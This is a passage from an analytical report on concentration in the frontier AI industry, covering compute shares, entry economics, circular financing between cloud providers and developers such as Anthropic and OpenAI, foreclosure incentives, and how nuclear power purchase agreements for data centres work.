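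The largest companies are also nearing the limit of what they can pay for from their own earnings. Fitzgerald calculates that, as of October 2026, the four hyperscalers' combined free cash flow (the money left after running costs and capital spending) over the previous 12 months was $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year earlier. It was negative in the third quarter for Amazon, Google and Meta. Future growth will therefore depend more on borrowing and on investors' confidence. If investors lost confidence, stand-alone developers would probably have to cut back first, because they have no advertising or retail business to support them. The premise is strong for the ownership of infrastructure but weaker for developers, because there it depends on investors financing only a few of them.

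### Premise 3: revenue, compute and better models

A company with more revenue can afford more compute. If it uses the compute to build a better model, it should attract more customers and more investment. Anthropic's annualised revenue, for example, rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and in April the company agreed large expansions with Amazon and Google and added CoreWeave as a supplier.

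Epoch AI illustrates where this could lead. Suppose the top two developers together use 20% of the world's AI compute. They quadruple their compute every year, as OpenAI did up to 2025, while the world's total triples. Each year their share is multiplied by 4/3, which means they grow 33% faster than the world:

*share after t years = 20% × (4/3)ᵗ*

After two and a half years the share is 20% × 2.05, or about 41%. After five years it is 20% × 4.21, or about 84%, which Epoch AI rounds to 80%. The table uses the same assumptions year by year, with the world's starting compute set to 100.

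| Year | World | Top two | Everyone else | Top two's share | Growth of everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 80 | 20% | |
| 1 | 300 | 80 | 220 | 27% | 2.8-fold |
| 2 | 900 | 320 | 580 | 36% | 2.6-fold |
| 3 | 2,700 | 1,280 | 1,420 | 47% | 2.4-fold |
| 4 | 8,100 | 5,120 | 2,980 | 63% | 2.1-fold |
| 5 | 24,300 | 20,480 | 3,820 | 84% | 1.3-fold |

In the sixth year the two leaders would need 81,920 units, but the world would have only 72,900. Their share would reach 100% after about 5.6 years, so they cannot keep up this pace. Well before then, they would have to take chips from advertising systems, scientific software and every other developer. The last column shows how severe this squeeze would be by the fifth year.

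The leaders could escape the limit if the world's total compute grew faster, but that would soon become unaffordable. Chips have been getting about 30% more cost-effective each year, so for the world's compute to grow fourfold a year, spending on it would have to grow about threefold (4 ÷ 1.3). Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach about $9 trillion in 2029, or around 8% of today's world output. Epoch AI concludes that such growth is feasible only if AI greatly accelerates the economy. Amodei similarly told Patel that AI might raise economic growth to 10–20% a year, but that compute, which is growing threefold a year, cannot outpace the economy indefinitely.

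The result depends heavily on the gap between the two growth rates. If the leaders grew only 10% faster than the world, they would need more than seven years to double their share. Epoch AI calls its example naive, and it is more useful for showing how soon growth at current rates would reach a limit than as a forecast of 80%.

The projection does not show that revenue is driving the process. Amodei illustrated a developer's finances with hypothetical round numbers. A model that cost $1 billion to train brings in $4 billion the following year and costs $1 billion to run, so it earns $2 billion. Meanwhile, the company spends $10 billion training the next model. The company therefore loses money even though each model is profitable, and investors cover the difference. A developer could keep up despite weaker sales for as long as investors believed in it, or fall behind despite strong sales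 if they lost confidence.

The market's early history also suggests that an early lead does not secure a later one. At the end of 2023, OpenAI's models powered 69% of the generative AI market, including Microsoft's products, while Google DeepMind had 7%. By the end of 2025, it was unclear whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind used more compute. Anthropic, which the 2023 figures did not list separately, was probably adding compute faster than OpenAI.

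Revenue still matters because it helps attract investors. Epoch AI expects Anthropic's and OpenAI's rapid sales growth to bring in enough funding for them to take a larger share of compute, which seems likely for the next year or two. It is less clear what happens once their growth slows. If the leaders' training budgets levelled off, the fixed cost of reaching the frontier would rise more slowly, and companies just behind would find it easier to catch up.

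### Premise 4: whether others can keep up

Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a result that costs $1 today will cost about 8 cents in one year and less than 1 cent in two. Any company can then offer what was recently a frontier capability at a very low price.

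This estimate concerns the cost of using a model to reach a fixed level of performance. Meanwhile, the best models keep improving, and the leading developers benefit from the same efficiency gains as everyone else. Cheaper computation therefore helps smaller companies most in uses where last year's performance is good enough. Amodei told Patel that making a chatbot smarter no longer helps the average consumer very much. He contrasted advice to restart a computer, which may be worth a few cents, with advice to a pharmaceutical company on changing a molecule, which could be worth tens of millions of dollars. Customers with simple questions have many adequate suppliers, so the premise is most plausible for those with the hardest problems, who will pay a great deal for a small improvement.

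Open-weight models put further pressure on prices. In late 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are still some months behind the best closed ones, so Grogan goes too far in arguing that they have already reached the frontier and that large-scale pre-training is no longer a lasting advantage. But the lag is short enough to limit what the leaders can charge, because a customer can wait or accept slightly worse results. It also leaves each new closed model little time to earn back its cost.

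Open-weight models still cost money to train. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta could afford to give away its Llama models because it earned its money from advertising. Meta was also behind its rivals at the time and had little chance of selling a weaker model. A company in that position may stop releasing its weights once it catches up. Running an open-weight model for many users also takes a large number of specialised chips. Open weights could therefore increase the number of companies that offer AI services while the same few companies continue to control the infrastructure.

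Neoclouds offer smaller developers an alternative to renting from the hyperscalers. They have grown quickly, but the hyperscalers' share of the world's AI compute has risen. Total compute roughly tripled during 2025, so neoclouds and other owners could expand very fast and still lose share. Neoclouds also rent much of their capacity to the largest companies, including OpenAI and Meta. Their growth is evidence against concentrated ownership of compute, but it counts against consolidation among AI developers only if smaller developers get the chips.

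The top provider had only 19% of usage in Akimitsu's OpenRouter data, which seems to support the sceptics. But OpenRouter attracts developers who want to compare and switch between models, so it probably overstates how willing most customers are to switch. It does show that switching is technically easy. A developer whose software works with several models can move its business within a day, which is rarely possible with a database or a corporate cloud account.

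Smaller groups might also train models together. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes two alternatives to a single giant data centre: distributed training, in which one company coordinates several sites, and decentralised training, in which many participants contribute chips over the internet with nobody in charge. Both rely on new algorithms that reduce how much data the chips must exchange, often by a factor of up to 500. Participants' computers synchronised only once every 38 minutes while training INTELLECT-1, a decentralised model.

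By 2025, start-ups had used these methods to train models with about 10 billion parameters on chips in different continents, but they performed worse than ordinary models of similar size. Kryś and colleagues expect hyperscalers to keep their lead because they can adopt any useful technique and have far more chips to use it on. By their estimate, the main decentralised-training start-ups had raised about $145 million in total, roughly what the four hyperscalers spent every hour and a half in the third quarter of 2026.

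Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, similarly concludes that open weights, cheaper inference and rented capacity lower some barriers, but that a newcomer still depends on advanced chips, large clouds and access to customers. The fourth premise is false as a general claim, since many companies can keep up well enough to sell useful AI services. It is much more defensible for the most demanding tasks, where customers want the best model available.

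### Why the number could be two or ten

High fixed costs limit how many companies a market can support, but the limit depends on how much profit there is to share. Economists often start with the Cournot model, which Amodei also mentioned to Patel. Each company decides how much to produce, and the total determines the price. With identical companies and a demand curve that is a straight line, the profit of each one before fixed costs is:

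*profit per company = 4M ÷ (n + 1)²*

*n* is the number of companies and *M* is the profit a monopolist would make before fixed costs. Companies enter until the next one could not cover its fixed cost.

Suppose that staying at the frontier costs $20 billion a year. The market can support three companies once *M* reaches $80 billion, four at $125 billion, five at $180 billion and six at $245 billion. A forecast of three to five companies is therefore correct only if *M* is between 4 and about 12 times the fixed cost. Nobody can predict either quantity that precisely several years ahead. If *M* were $180 billion, doubling the fixed cost to $40 billion would reduce the number of companies from five to three.

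The number of companies the market can support also depends on how they compete. If rival models were identical and their developers competed purely on price, the price would fall to the cost of running the models. Nobody would recover the cost of training, and eventually the market could support only one company. Korinek and Vipra thought in November 2024 that competition was close to this. Users preferred OpenAI's best model to Google's only about 55% of the time, and observers noted that prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Amodei, by contrast, says that developers now earn high margins on running their models, and that Claude, GPT and Gemini are good at different things. Such specialisation leaves room for more companies, because a developer can charge more to customers who prefer its model.

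Developers also partly choose their fixed costs. As the market grows, they may compete by raising their research budgets, so a market ten times larger might support no more developers than before. National governments could increase the number of developers by supporting an unprofitable domestic one or by keeping out foreign models. If the United States and China each had three leading companies, there would be six worldwide, even if customers in each country could choose from only three.

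Amodei's comparison with cloud computing is also less precise than it sounds, because whether the cloud industry has three providers depends on how large a company has to be to count. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have 61% of cloud infrastructure revenue, and dozens of other companies share the remaining 39%.

Amodei also gave a reason his forecast could be wrong. If AI models become able to build other AI models, the expertise that protects today's leaders could spread throughout the economy. He expects this only well after AI has become far more capable than it is now. Expertise is also just one of the barriers to entry, and a newcomer with an AI model that could do excellent research would still need chips to run it.

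### What entry or exit would count against the forecast

A fair test of this argument needs a definition of a frontier provider. One possible definition is an independent company whose best model performs about as well as the leader's on difficult work for at least two generations of models. Two generations are needed because a company may not keep its position after one good release, as xAI's history suggests.

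The forecast would be wrong if seven or eight companies met this definition in 2030. The strongest counterexample would be an entrant with neither a hyperscaler's income nor a billionaire founder, because its success would undermine the claim that only a few companies can finance frontier AI. An open-weight developer that matched the leaders on release day several times in a row would undermine the fourth premise just as much. Meta's entry is weaker evidence because the company was already among the five developers with the most compute, but it shows that a late starter with enough money can still enter. Fitzgerald quotes Meta as saying that Muse is very compute-intensive to run and that it expects to improve the model's cost efficiency more than tenfold within a year. If Meta fails to do so and withdraws, the case for consolidation will be stronger.

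Several smaller developers have already given up much of their independence. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal, and Amazon and Google DeepMind made similar arrangements with Adept and Character.ai. These exits fit the forecast of three to five providers, but further exits could leave fewer than three. In an extreme version of Epoch AI's illustration, Google and Meta would fall behind and only OpenAI and Anthropic would remain, in which case the forecast would have underestimated concentration.

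A financial crash could remove several companies at once. Marciniak describes how American telecommunications companies raised their capital spending from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then cut it to $49 billion by 2002. WorldCom, Global Crossing and many smaller companies failed, although demand for digital communication kept growing and internet companies later used the fibre they had laid. The hyperscalers, today's largest investors, are more profitable than those companies were, so they would be more likely to survive a similar collapse than the developers that rent from them. Newcomers might then be able to rent or buy data centres cheaply, but they would have to act quickly, because AI chips lose value much faster than fibre does.

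## Cloud providers as investors, suppliers and rivals of AI developers

Amazon owns part of Anthropic, rents it computing capacity, sells its models to businesses and develops competing models of its own. Google and Microsoft do the same with developers they have invested in. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore depend on cloud providers for chips, and those providers profit from the developers' success but also lose customers to them.

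As an investor, a cloud provider gains when the AI developer's shares rise, and as a supplier, it collects rent for its chips. As a distributor, it offers the developer's models to its own cloud customers, through services such as Amazon's Bedrock, and takes a fee on the sales. As a competitor, it loses business when customers prefer the developer's model. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) traces these roles through the registration statement that Anthropic filed in October 2026 before listing its shares. Nvidia invests in Anthropic and supplies chips through the clouds, but does not sell a rival frontier model.

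Distribution has become a larger part of Anthropic's relationship with cloud providers. Cloud marketplaces brought in 11% of its revenue in 2023 and 48% in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026).

### One cycle of investment and spending

Amazon's April 2026 agreement with Anthropic shows how the money moves.

1. Amazon invested $5 billion and promised up to $20 billion more if Anthropic reached certain milestones, according to Allmind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.
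2. In the same agreement, Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, as Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* records.
3. Anthropic trains and runs its models on Amazon's chips and pays for them. Amazon counts the payments as revenue.
4. Anthropic's sales grow, and other investors pay more for its shares. Amazon then raises the value of its own holding and reports the increase as a gain. The gain was $9.5 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026), and $16.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Rijo.
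5. At the higher share price, Anthropic can raise more money while giving up less of the company, and it can spend some of that money on more compute.

Amazon's stake rises in value, although its percentage of the company usually falls as Anthropic issues new shares.

In a simplified example, a cloud provider pays $10 billion for a tenth of a developer. The developer spends $8 billion of this on the provider's cloud, and the computing costs the provider $5 billion to supply. A new investor then values the developer at twice the earlier price. Ignoring dilution, the provider reports $8 billion of revenue and a $10 billion gain on its shares, but has $7 billion less cash than when it started. The cycle can raise reported revenue and profit for a while, but it cannot produce cash, which has to come from the developer's customers or from other investors.

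### How circular the money is

Grogan argues that this arrangement inflated the whole industry. An ordinary investor presses a start-up to spend less on infrastructure, but a cloud provider that invests in one earns revenue from that spending. High training costs then help justify the start-up's next valuation. Grogan also objects that Amazon values much of its stake with internal models, which put it at $60.6 billion in February 2026.

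*Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that that figure had reached $238.7 billion by 30 September. Convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, made up $146.2 billion of the total. Anthropic valued the same notes at $130.5 billion on the same day. The $15.7 billion difference supports Grogan's complaint that these valuations are partly a matter of judgment.

Anthropic's stock market listing in November provided an outside check on Amazon's valuation of its holdings in the company. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), and its shares closed the first day at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). Amazon had valued its notes at about $79 a share and its preferred stock at about $56. At $97, the two holdings would be worth roughly $338 billion.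 Amazon's valuations were below the market price, though stock market investors can also be too optimistic.

The description of a closed circle, in which Anthropic pays for compute with its suppliers' money, fitted 2025 much better than it fits 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. It had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Customers must therefore have paid for most of the compute, which was not true a year earlier. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs were about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 but only 55% of it in the first half of 2026.

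The size of the contracts supports the same conclusion. Even if Amazon pays the full $25 billion it promised in April, that will cover less than a quarter of the $110 billion Anthropic must spend on Amazon's cloud.

Cash balances leave out one kind of supplier finance, where the supplier accepts debt as payment. Broadcom, which makes Google's TPUs, agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic instead of cash rent for chips (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The notes normally carry 9% annual interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter. An unpaid $1 billion would grow to about $1.56 billion after five years. Broadcom thus finances its own sales and would lose money if Anthropic could not repay.

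The payments between cloud providers and AI developers can fairly be called circular, but that does not show that the demand is false. The arrangement does carry a risk that investors could easily overlook. If Anthropic's customers left, Amazon would lose rent, distribution fees and the value of its Anthropic shares at the same time.

### OpenAI and its suppliers

Microsoft was OpenAI's only large cloud provider for years and invested about $13 billion in it. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of the new company. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's new compute contracts, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Microsoft's cloud, Azure.

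Microsoft and OpenAI changed their terms again in April 2026. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI may sell its products through any cloud. By October, OpenAI's models were on all three major American clouds, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms* (2026). Microsoft is free to compete directly with OpenAI using its own frontier models, as Sweezy (2026) explains in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*.

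Under the April agreement, OpenAI still pays Microsoft a percentage of its revenue, reportedly 20%, but only until 2030 and up to a fixed total. Previously, the payments could have ended early if an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue from selling OpenAI's models.

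The cap could affect OpenAI's prices. With an uncapped 20% share, OpenAI keeps 80 cents of each extra dollar of sales, so it must charge at least $1.25 to break even on a service that costs $1 to provide. If OpenAI is certain to reach the cap, the payments work like a fixed debt that an extra sale doesn't increase, so OpenAI could profitably charge less than $1.25.

Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including the revenue share, according to *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026). Revenue from OpenAI in the following quarter was $10 billion, about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue, according to *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (24matins, 2026).

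Amazon has become an investor in OpenAI as well as its supplier. It completed a $50 billion investment by July 2026 and holds roughly 5% of the company, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. Oracle and CoreWeave mainly rent computing capacity to OpenAI. Oracle's contract, signed in 2025, is reportedly worth about $300 billion over five years, and CoreWeave had announced contracts with OpenAI worth $22.4 billion by September 2025. Neither develops frontier models, so they have less reason than Microsoft or Amazon to hold back a successful customer.

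### Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments

Anthropic spread its business across several clouds earlier than OpenAI did. The table compares the two developers' main partners.

| Developer | Partner | Partner's investment | Compute contracts | Competing models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft | About 27% in October 2025 | $250 billion of further purchases | Yes |
| OpenAI | Amazon | $50 billion, about 5% | Multi-year cloud contracts | Yes |
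| OpenAI | Oracle | None known | About $300 billion, reportedly | No |
| OpenAI | CoreWeave | None known | $22.4 billion by September 2025 | No |
| Anthropic | Amazon | Nonvoting, capped at 12% | At least $110.0 billion to 2036 | Yes |
| Anthropic | Google | Nonvoting, capped at 14.99% | At least $121.3 billion to 2033 | Yes |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | Up to $5 billion | At least $44.9 billion to 2033 | Yes |
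| Anthropic | SpaceX | None known | Up to $120.5 billion | Yes |
| Anthropic | CoreWeave | None known | Amount not public | No |

In its amended filing of 2 November 2026, Anthropic put its future commitments at $895.4 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Another amendment eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion. About half of that total falls before the end of 2030, and some payments run to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

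Some of these commitments are much firmer than others. Sean (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft make up 31% of the $895.4 billion. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. It can cancel the Amazon contract only if Amazon seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach. The Microsoft contract also lets Anthropic cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered.

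Conditions or termination rights apply to $213.8 billion (24%) of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in AI commitments, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). The total excludes additional Google TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031, which Anthropic expects to cost $125–150 billion.

Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026. This is slightly more than its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion would bring in over a year, about $68 billion. It has $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it can easily make the payments for a year or two, but later payments depend on its revenue continuing to grow.

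### The Federal Trade Commission's findings

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two main US competition agencies, examined earlier versions of these deals. In January 2025 its staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, which covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. A year earlier, the FTC had ordered the five companies to hand over information.

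The staff found that the cloud providers received equity, rights to a share of revenue, and varying rights to consultation, control and exclusivity. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on their partner's cloud. In return they got large amounts of compute, sometimes at a discount. The partners also exchanged sensitive information, including technical details of models and chips.

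The report raised concerns about competition. The partnerships could make it harder for other developers to obtain compute and skilled engineers, make it more expensive for partner developers to switch clouds, and give the cloud providers technical and business information that their competitors lack. The report did not conclude that any company had broken the law.

Exclusivity has weakened greatly since then, particularly for OpenAI. Cloud providers' formal control over Anthropic also looks limited. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its business partners are the main holders of a class of stock that normally carries no vote. But a supplier can have influence without votes. Rijo found in the contracts that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue. Amazon's funding depends partly on how much computing capacity Anthropic takes.

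The minimum payments have made the concern about switching costs more serious. Anthropic can use any other cloud that has free capacity, but it would still owe Google and Amazon their minimums.

A newer concern is that the same companies invest in competing developers. In March 2026 Grogan described two blocs, with Microsoft behind OpenAI and Amazon and Google behind Anthropic, but Amazon and Microsoft now own parts of both developers. A shareholder in two competitors gains little when one takes customers from the other, so it may prefer that they do not compete too hard on price. Nonvoting shares make it harder to act on that preference but do not remove it.

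### Foreclosure and its three conditions

Foreclosure means shutting rivals out or raising their costs by using control over an input they need. A cloud provider could refuse to renew a developer's contract. It could also act less visibly by delivering capacity late, keeping the newest chips for itself or raising the developer's fees. The European Commission's 2008 guidelines on mergers between companies at different stages of a supply chain set out three conditions: the supplier must have the ability to foreclose, it must have an incentive to do so, and the result must harm competition.

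A cloud provider's **ability** to harm a developer by withholding capacity depends on whether the developer can find another supplier. This ability is greater during a shortage, when even a small supplier may be impossible to replace. Contracts reduce it until they expire, because a provider that cut off a tenant could owe damages and lose the minimum payments. Developers are more exposed when they need new capacity, because no contract covers it yet.

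**Incentive** is a matter of arithmetic. In a simple version, a provider that forecloses a rival changes its annual profit by:

*gain = sales won by its own models × profit margin − profit lost on renting chips*

Suppose a developer pays a cloud provider $15 billion a year for computing capacity, of which $6 billion is profit for the provider. If the provider withdrew that capacity, the developer would lose $20 billion of sales. If a quarter of those sales went to the provider's own models at a 50% margin, the provider would gain $2.5 billion in profit but lose the $6 billion. Withdrawing the capacity would raise its profit only if its models won more than 60% of the lost sales.

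The result can reverse when chips are scarce. If other customers immediately rented the same chips at the same price, the provider would lose no rental profit and would gain $2.5 billion a year. This case is realistic because Amazon's customers take new chips almost as fast as the company installs them, according to its chief executive, Andy Jassy (鲍, 2026, *现金流"烧穿了"！亚马逊电话会*).

The equity stakes that worry critics of circular finance, however, also give cloud providers a reason to keep supplying their competitors. If a developer's market value fell by about $18 billion, a provider with a 14% stake would lose $2.5 billion, enough to cancel a full year's gain. Revenue sharing has a similar effect, because Microsoft earns money from OpenAI's sales even when they take place on Amazon's cloud.

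Of the three large clouds, Google probably has the strongest incentive to restrict Anthropic's access to computing or customers, since Gemini could win many of Claude's customers. Amazon's models would win fewer, and Amazon's strategy depends on offering a wide choice. Amazon's Andy Jassy expects six to eight comparable frontier models within two or three years, with most companies using several, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicts only three or four developers. Each forecast suits the company making it. Amazon, for example, benefits if models are interchangeable because it sells those of many developers.

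**Effect** refers to the consequences for customers, not only for the developer. Competition would suffer little if Anthropic lost capacity but OpenAI, Google and others could serve its customers equally well at similar prices. The loss of one company would matter much more if only three or four could handle the hardest tasks.

A cloud provider may give its own products priority without intending to weaken a rival. In January 2026 Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told investors that Azure's growth would have exceeded 40% if Azure had received all the newly installed chips. Microsoft had kept some for its own products and research. A customer waiting for capacity would face the same delay whatever the motive, which makes partial foreclosure difficult to prove.

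### Dependence and bargaining power

Developers are less dependent on any one cloud than they were in 2024. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and manages the chips as a single pool. This gives it a credible way to shift work when a supplier raises prices or delivers late.

Having several suppliers helps less when none has spare capacity. Anthropic's minimum payments average about $16.5 billion a year to Google, $11 billion to Amazon and $6.7 billion to Microsoft over the contracts' terms. If Google withdrew, Amazon and Microsoft together would have to almost double what they supply under these contracts to replace it. Anthropic would also turn to smaller suppliers, as it did in 2026 when demand for its coding tools surprised it. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes that search as a scramble.

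The cloud providers also depend on the developers. OpenAI accounts for about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue, according to *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026). Anthropic's minimum commitment makes up about 19% of the $578 billion that customers have contracted to spend on Amazon's cloud. But Anthropic's yearly commitment equals only 1.5% of Amazon's total revenue, 2.1% of Microsoft's and 4.1% of that of Alphabet, Google's parent, Cape Fear Advisors calculate. Each provider could comfortably survive losing the contract, but Anthropic could not quickly replace the chips.

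SpaceX's decision to rent chips to Anthropic is the best real-world test of whether a company will supply a rival. SpaceX was training its own Grok 5 model at Colossus 2 when it signed the deal, according to its May 2026 filing (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic was to pay nearly $45 billion in rent for the Colossus data centres by May 2029, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). By October the agreements had grown to as much as $120.5 billion.

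SpaceX rents chips to Anthropic even though Grok competes with Claude. Leaving Anthropic short of capacity would probably have won Grok only a few of Claude's customers, while a year of Anthropic's commitment equals 63% of SpaceX's revenue, by Cape Fear Advisors' calculation. SpaceX also said it had enough capacity for its own models, according to WIRED's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year*. The rental therefore shows that a company with spare chips and a weaker product will supply a rival.

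Under the May terms, either side could end the agreement with 90 days' notice. If Grok caught up with Claude, or SpaceX ran short of chips, SpaceX might end the agreement, leaving Anthropic three months to replace the computing capacity.

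## How a long-term nuclear power contract works

Nuclear power contracts are much harder to leave than SpaceX's chip rental agreement with Anthropic, and technology companies often sign them several years before the first delivery. Most are power purchase agreements (PPAs), long-term contracts to buy a plant's output on terms fixed in advance.

### What the buyer pays for

A nuclear plant can sell three products. *Energy* is the electricity, measured in megawatt-hours. *Capacity* is the plant's availability when the grid is short of power, which earns money in markets such as PJM's. A *clean-energy certificate*, or environmental attribute, records that one megawatt-hour came from a carbon-free source, and a company can count the certificates it buys towards its climate targets. A power purchase agreement (PPA) may cover any combination of the three, so two contracts for 1,000 MW can be worth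 very different amounts.

Walmart is buying all three from Constellation's Dresden plant in Illinois (Walmart, 2026). It will take about 176 MW in two 15-year terms, starting in 2029 and 2030.

Meta's contract for Clinton, another Illinois plant, is harder to classify. Constellation announced it as a 20-year PPA for the plant's output, 1,121 MW from June 2027. In *Constellation and Meta PPA*, the law firm Foley & Lardner interprets the deal as a purchase of clean-energy attributes, not of electricity to run Meta's data centres directly. If so, Clinton's power will keep flowing to the grid, and Meta will still need an electricity supplier for each data centre.

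Including capacity in a contract can noticeably affect the price. At $300 per megawatt per day, a plant that runs 93% of the time earns about $13 from capacity for every megawatt-hour it generates (300 ÷ 24 ÷ 0.93). A seller is therefore better off with $90 per megawatt-hour for energy alone than with $100 for energy and capacity together.

The price may stay fixed for the whole term or rise each year. A price of $90 that rises by 2% a year reaches $131 in the twentieth year, so a starting price means little without the rule for increasing it.

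Deliveries can start years after a contract is signed. Nuclear News' *Second-quarter updates from Constellation* (2026) reports that Constellation signed PPAs for about 920 MW in that quarter, including Walmart's, all starting between 2029 and 2032. All but 30 MW will come from existing capacity, which the buyers are reserving years ahead, probably because their own sites will not need it sooner.

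### Who bears the risk of an outage or a delay

Reactors stop for refuelling and sometimes break down. Under a *unit-contingent* contract, the buyer pays only for what the reactor generates and must find other power when it stops. Under a contract for *firm* delivery, the seller must find the replacement. If a 100 MW contract is priced at $90 per MWh and the reactor is out for 30 days while the market price is $120, replacing the 72,000 MWh costs about $2.2 million more than the contract price. The buyer bears that extra cost under a unit-contingent contract, and the seller bears it under a firm one.

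A seller with many reactors can accept this risk more easily than a seller with one. According to Nuclear News, Constellation's fleet ran at 93% of full capacity in the second quarter of 2026, with 86 days of planned refuelling and 20 days of other outages across all its reactors. Constellation could stagger the refuelling and use one plant's output to replace another's.

Delay matters most when the seller still has to build or repair something. The buyer usually pays nothing until deliveries begin, so the seller loses revenue, and the buyer may have a finished data centre with no contracted power for it. Contracts often let the buyer leave if deliveries have not begun by a deadline, and some require compensation for late delivery. Companies rarely publish these clauses, although they can matter as much as the price.

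### Three ways to connect a buyer to a reactor

The buyer can build its data centre beside the plant and draw power from it directly, which is known as *co-location*. Engineers call this "behind the meter" when the electricity reaches the data centre without passing the meter that records what the plant sends to the grid. The buyer may get power sooner and avoid some transmission charges, but it needs another source whenever the reactor stops.

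Alternatively, the plant can send its power to the grid, and a utility can deliver the same amount to the buyer's data centres wherever they are. The buyer pays the normal charges for using the grid, and the contract sets the supplier and price of the power.

Under a purely financial contract, the plant sells its electricity on the wholesale market instead of delivering it to the data centre, which buys from its usual supplier. One company then pays the other the difference between the market price and an agreed price. Traders call this a contract for differences or a virtual PPA.

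### A financial contract in numbers

Suppose a data-centre company and the owner of a 1,000 MW reactor agree on $90 per megawatt-hour. For each megawatt-hour, the payment is:

*payment from buyer to plant = $90 − market price*

If the market price is $60, the buyer pays the plant $30. If it is $120, the result is −$30, so the plant pays the buyer $30. A reactor that runs 93% of the time generates about 8.15 million MWh a year, which gives these annual totals:

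| Market price | Plant's market sales | Contract payment | Plant's total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $489 million | Buyer pays $244 million | $733 million |
| $90 | $733 million | None | $733 million |
| $120 | $978 million | Plant pays $244 million | $733 million |

The plant's revenue no longer depends on the market price. The buyer's cost is also fixed if its own electricity bill follows the same market price. When that price is $60, the buyer pays $60 for power and $30 under the contract. When it is $120, the buyer pays $120 and gets $30 back, so its cost is $90 either way, before network charges. If its utility charges a fixed regulated rate instead, the contract adds risk, because a fall in the market price raises what the buyer owes under the contract without lowering its electricity bill.

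Predictable revenue helps the plant's owner borrow. Suppose the reactor costs $40 per megawatt-hour to run, or $326 million a year, and a bank wants income after running costs to be at least 1.5 times the yearly loan payments. Without a contract, a cautious bank might assume a price of $60, which leaves $163 million after running costs and supports payments of $109 million. With the contract, $407 million is left, which supports payments of $272 million. At 7% interest over 20 years, the owner could borrow about $2.9 billion instead of $1.15 billion.

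The contract doesn't remove every risk. If it covers a fixed quantity and the reactor breaks down while the market price is $120, the owner owes $30 per megawatt-hour and has no sales revenue to cover it. The price where the plant sits may also differ from the regional price in the contract. If the plant's power sells for $52 when the regional price is $60, the owner receives a total of $82 instead of $90.

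### Existing output: Amazon and Susquehanna

Susquehanna, in Pennsylvania, has two reactors with a combined capacity of 2,520 MW. Its main owner, Talen Energy, developed a data-centre campus next to the plant and sold it to Amazon in 2024. Amazon planned to take power directly from the plant and expand the campus to 960 MW.

PJM had an agreement with Talen and the local utility, PPL, that allowed 300 MW of demand at the site. In June 2024, PJM asked FERC to approve an increase to 480 MW. The utilities AEP Ohio and Exelon objected that Amazon would use the grid without paying the required fees, which would raise costs for other customers, according to Data Center Dynamics' *FERC blocks plan for Susquehanna nuclear plant interconnection to Amazon data center*.

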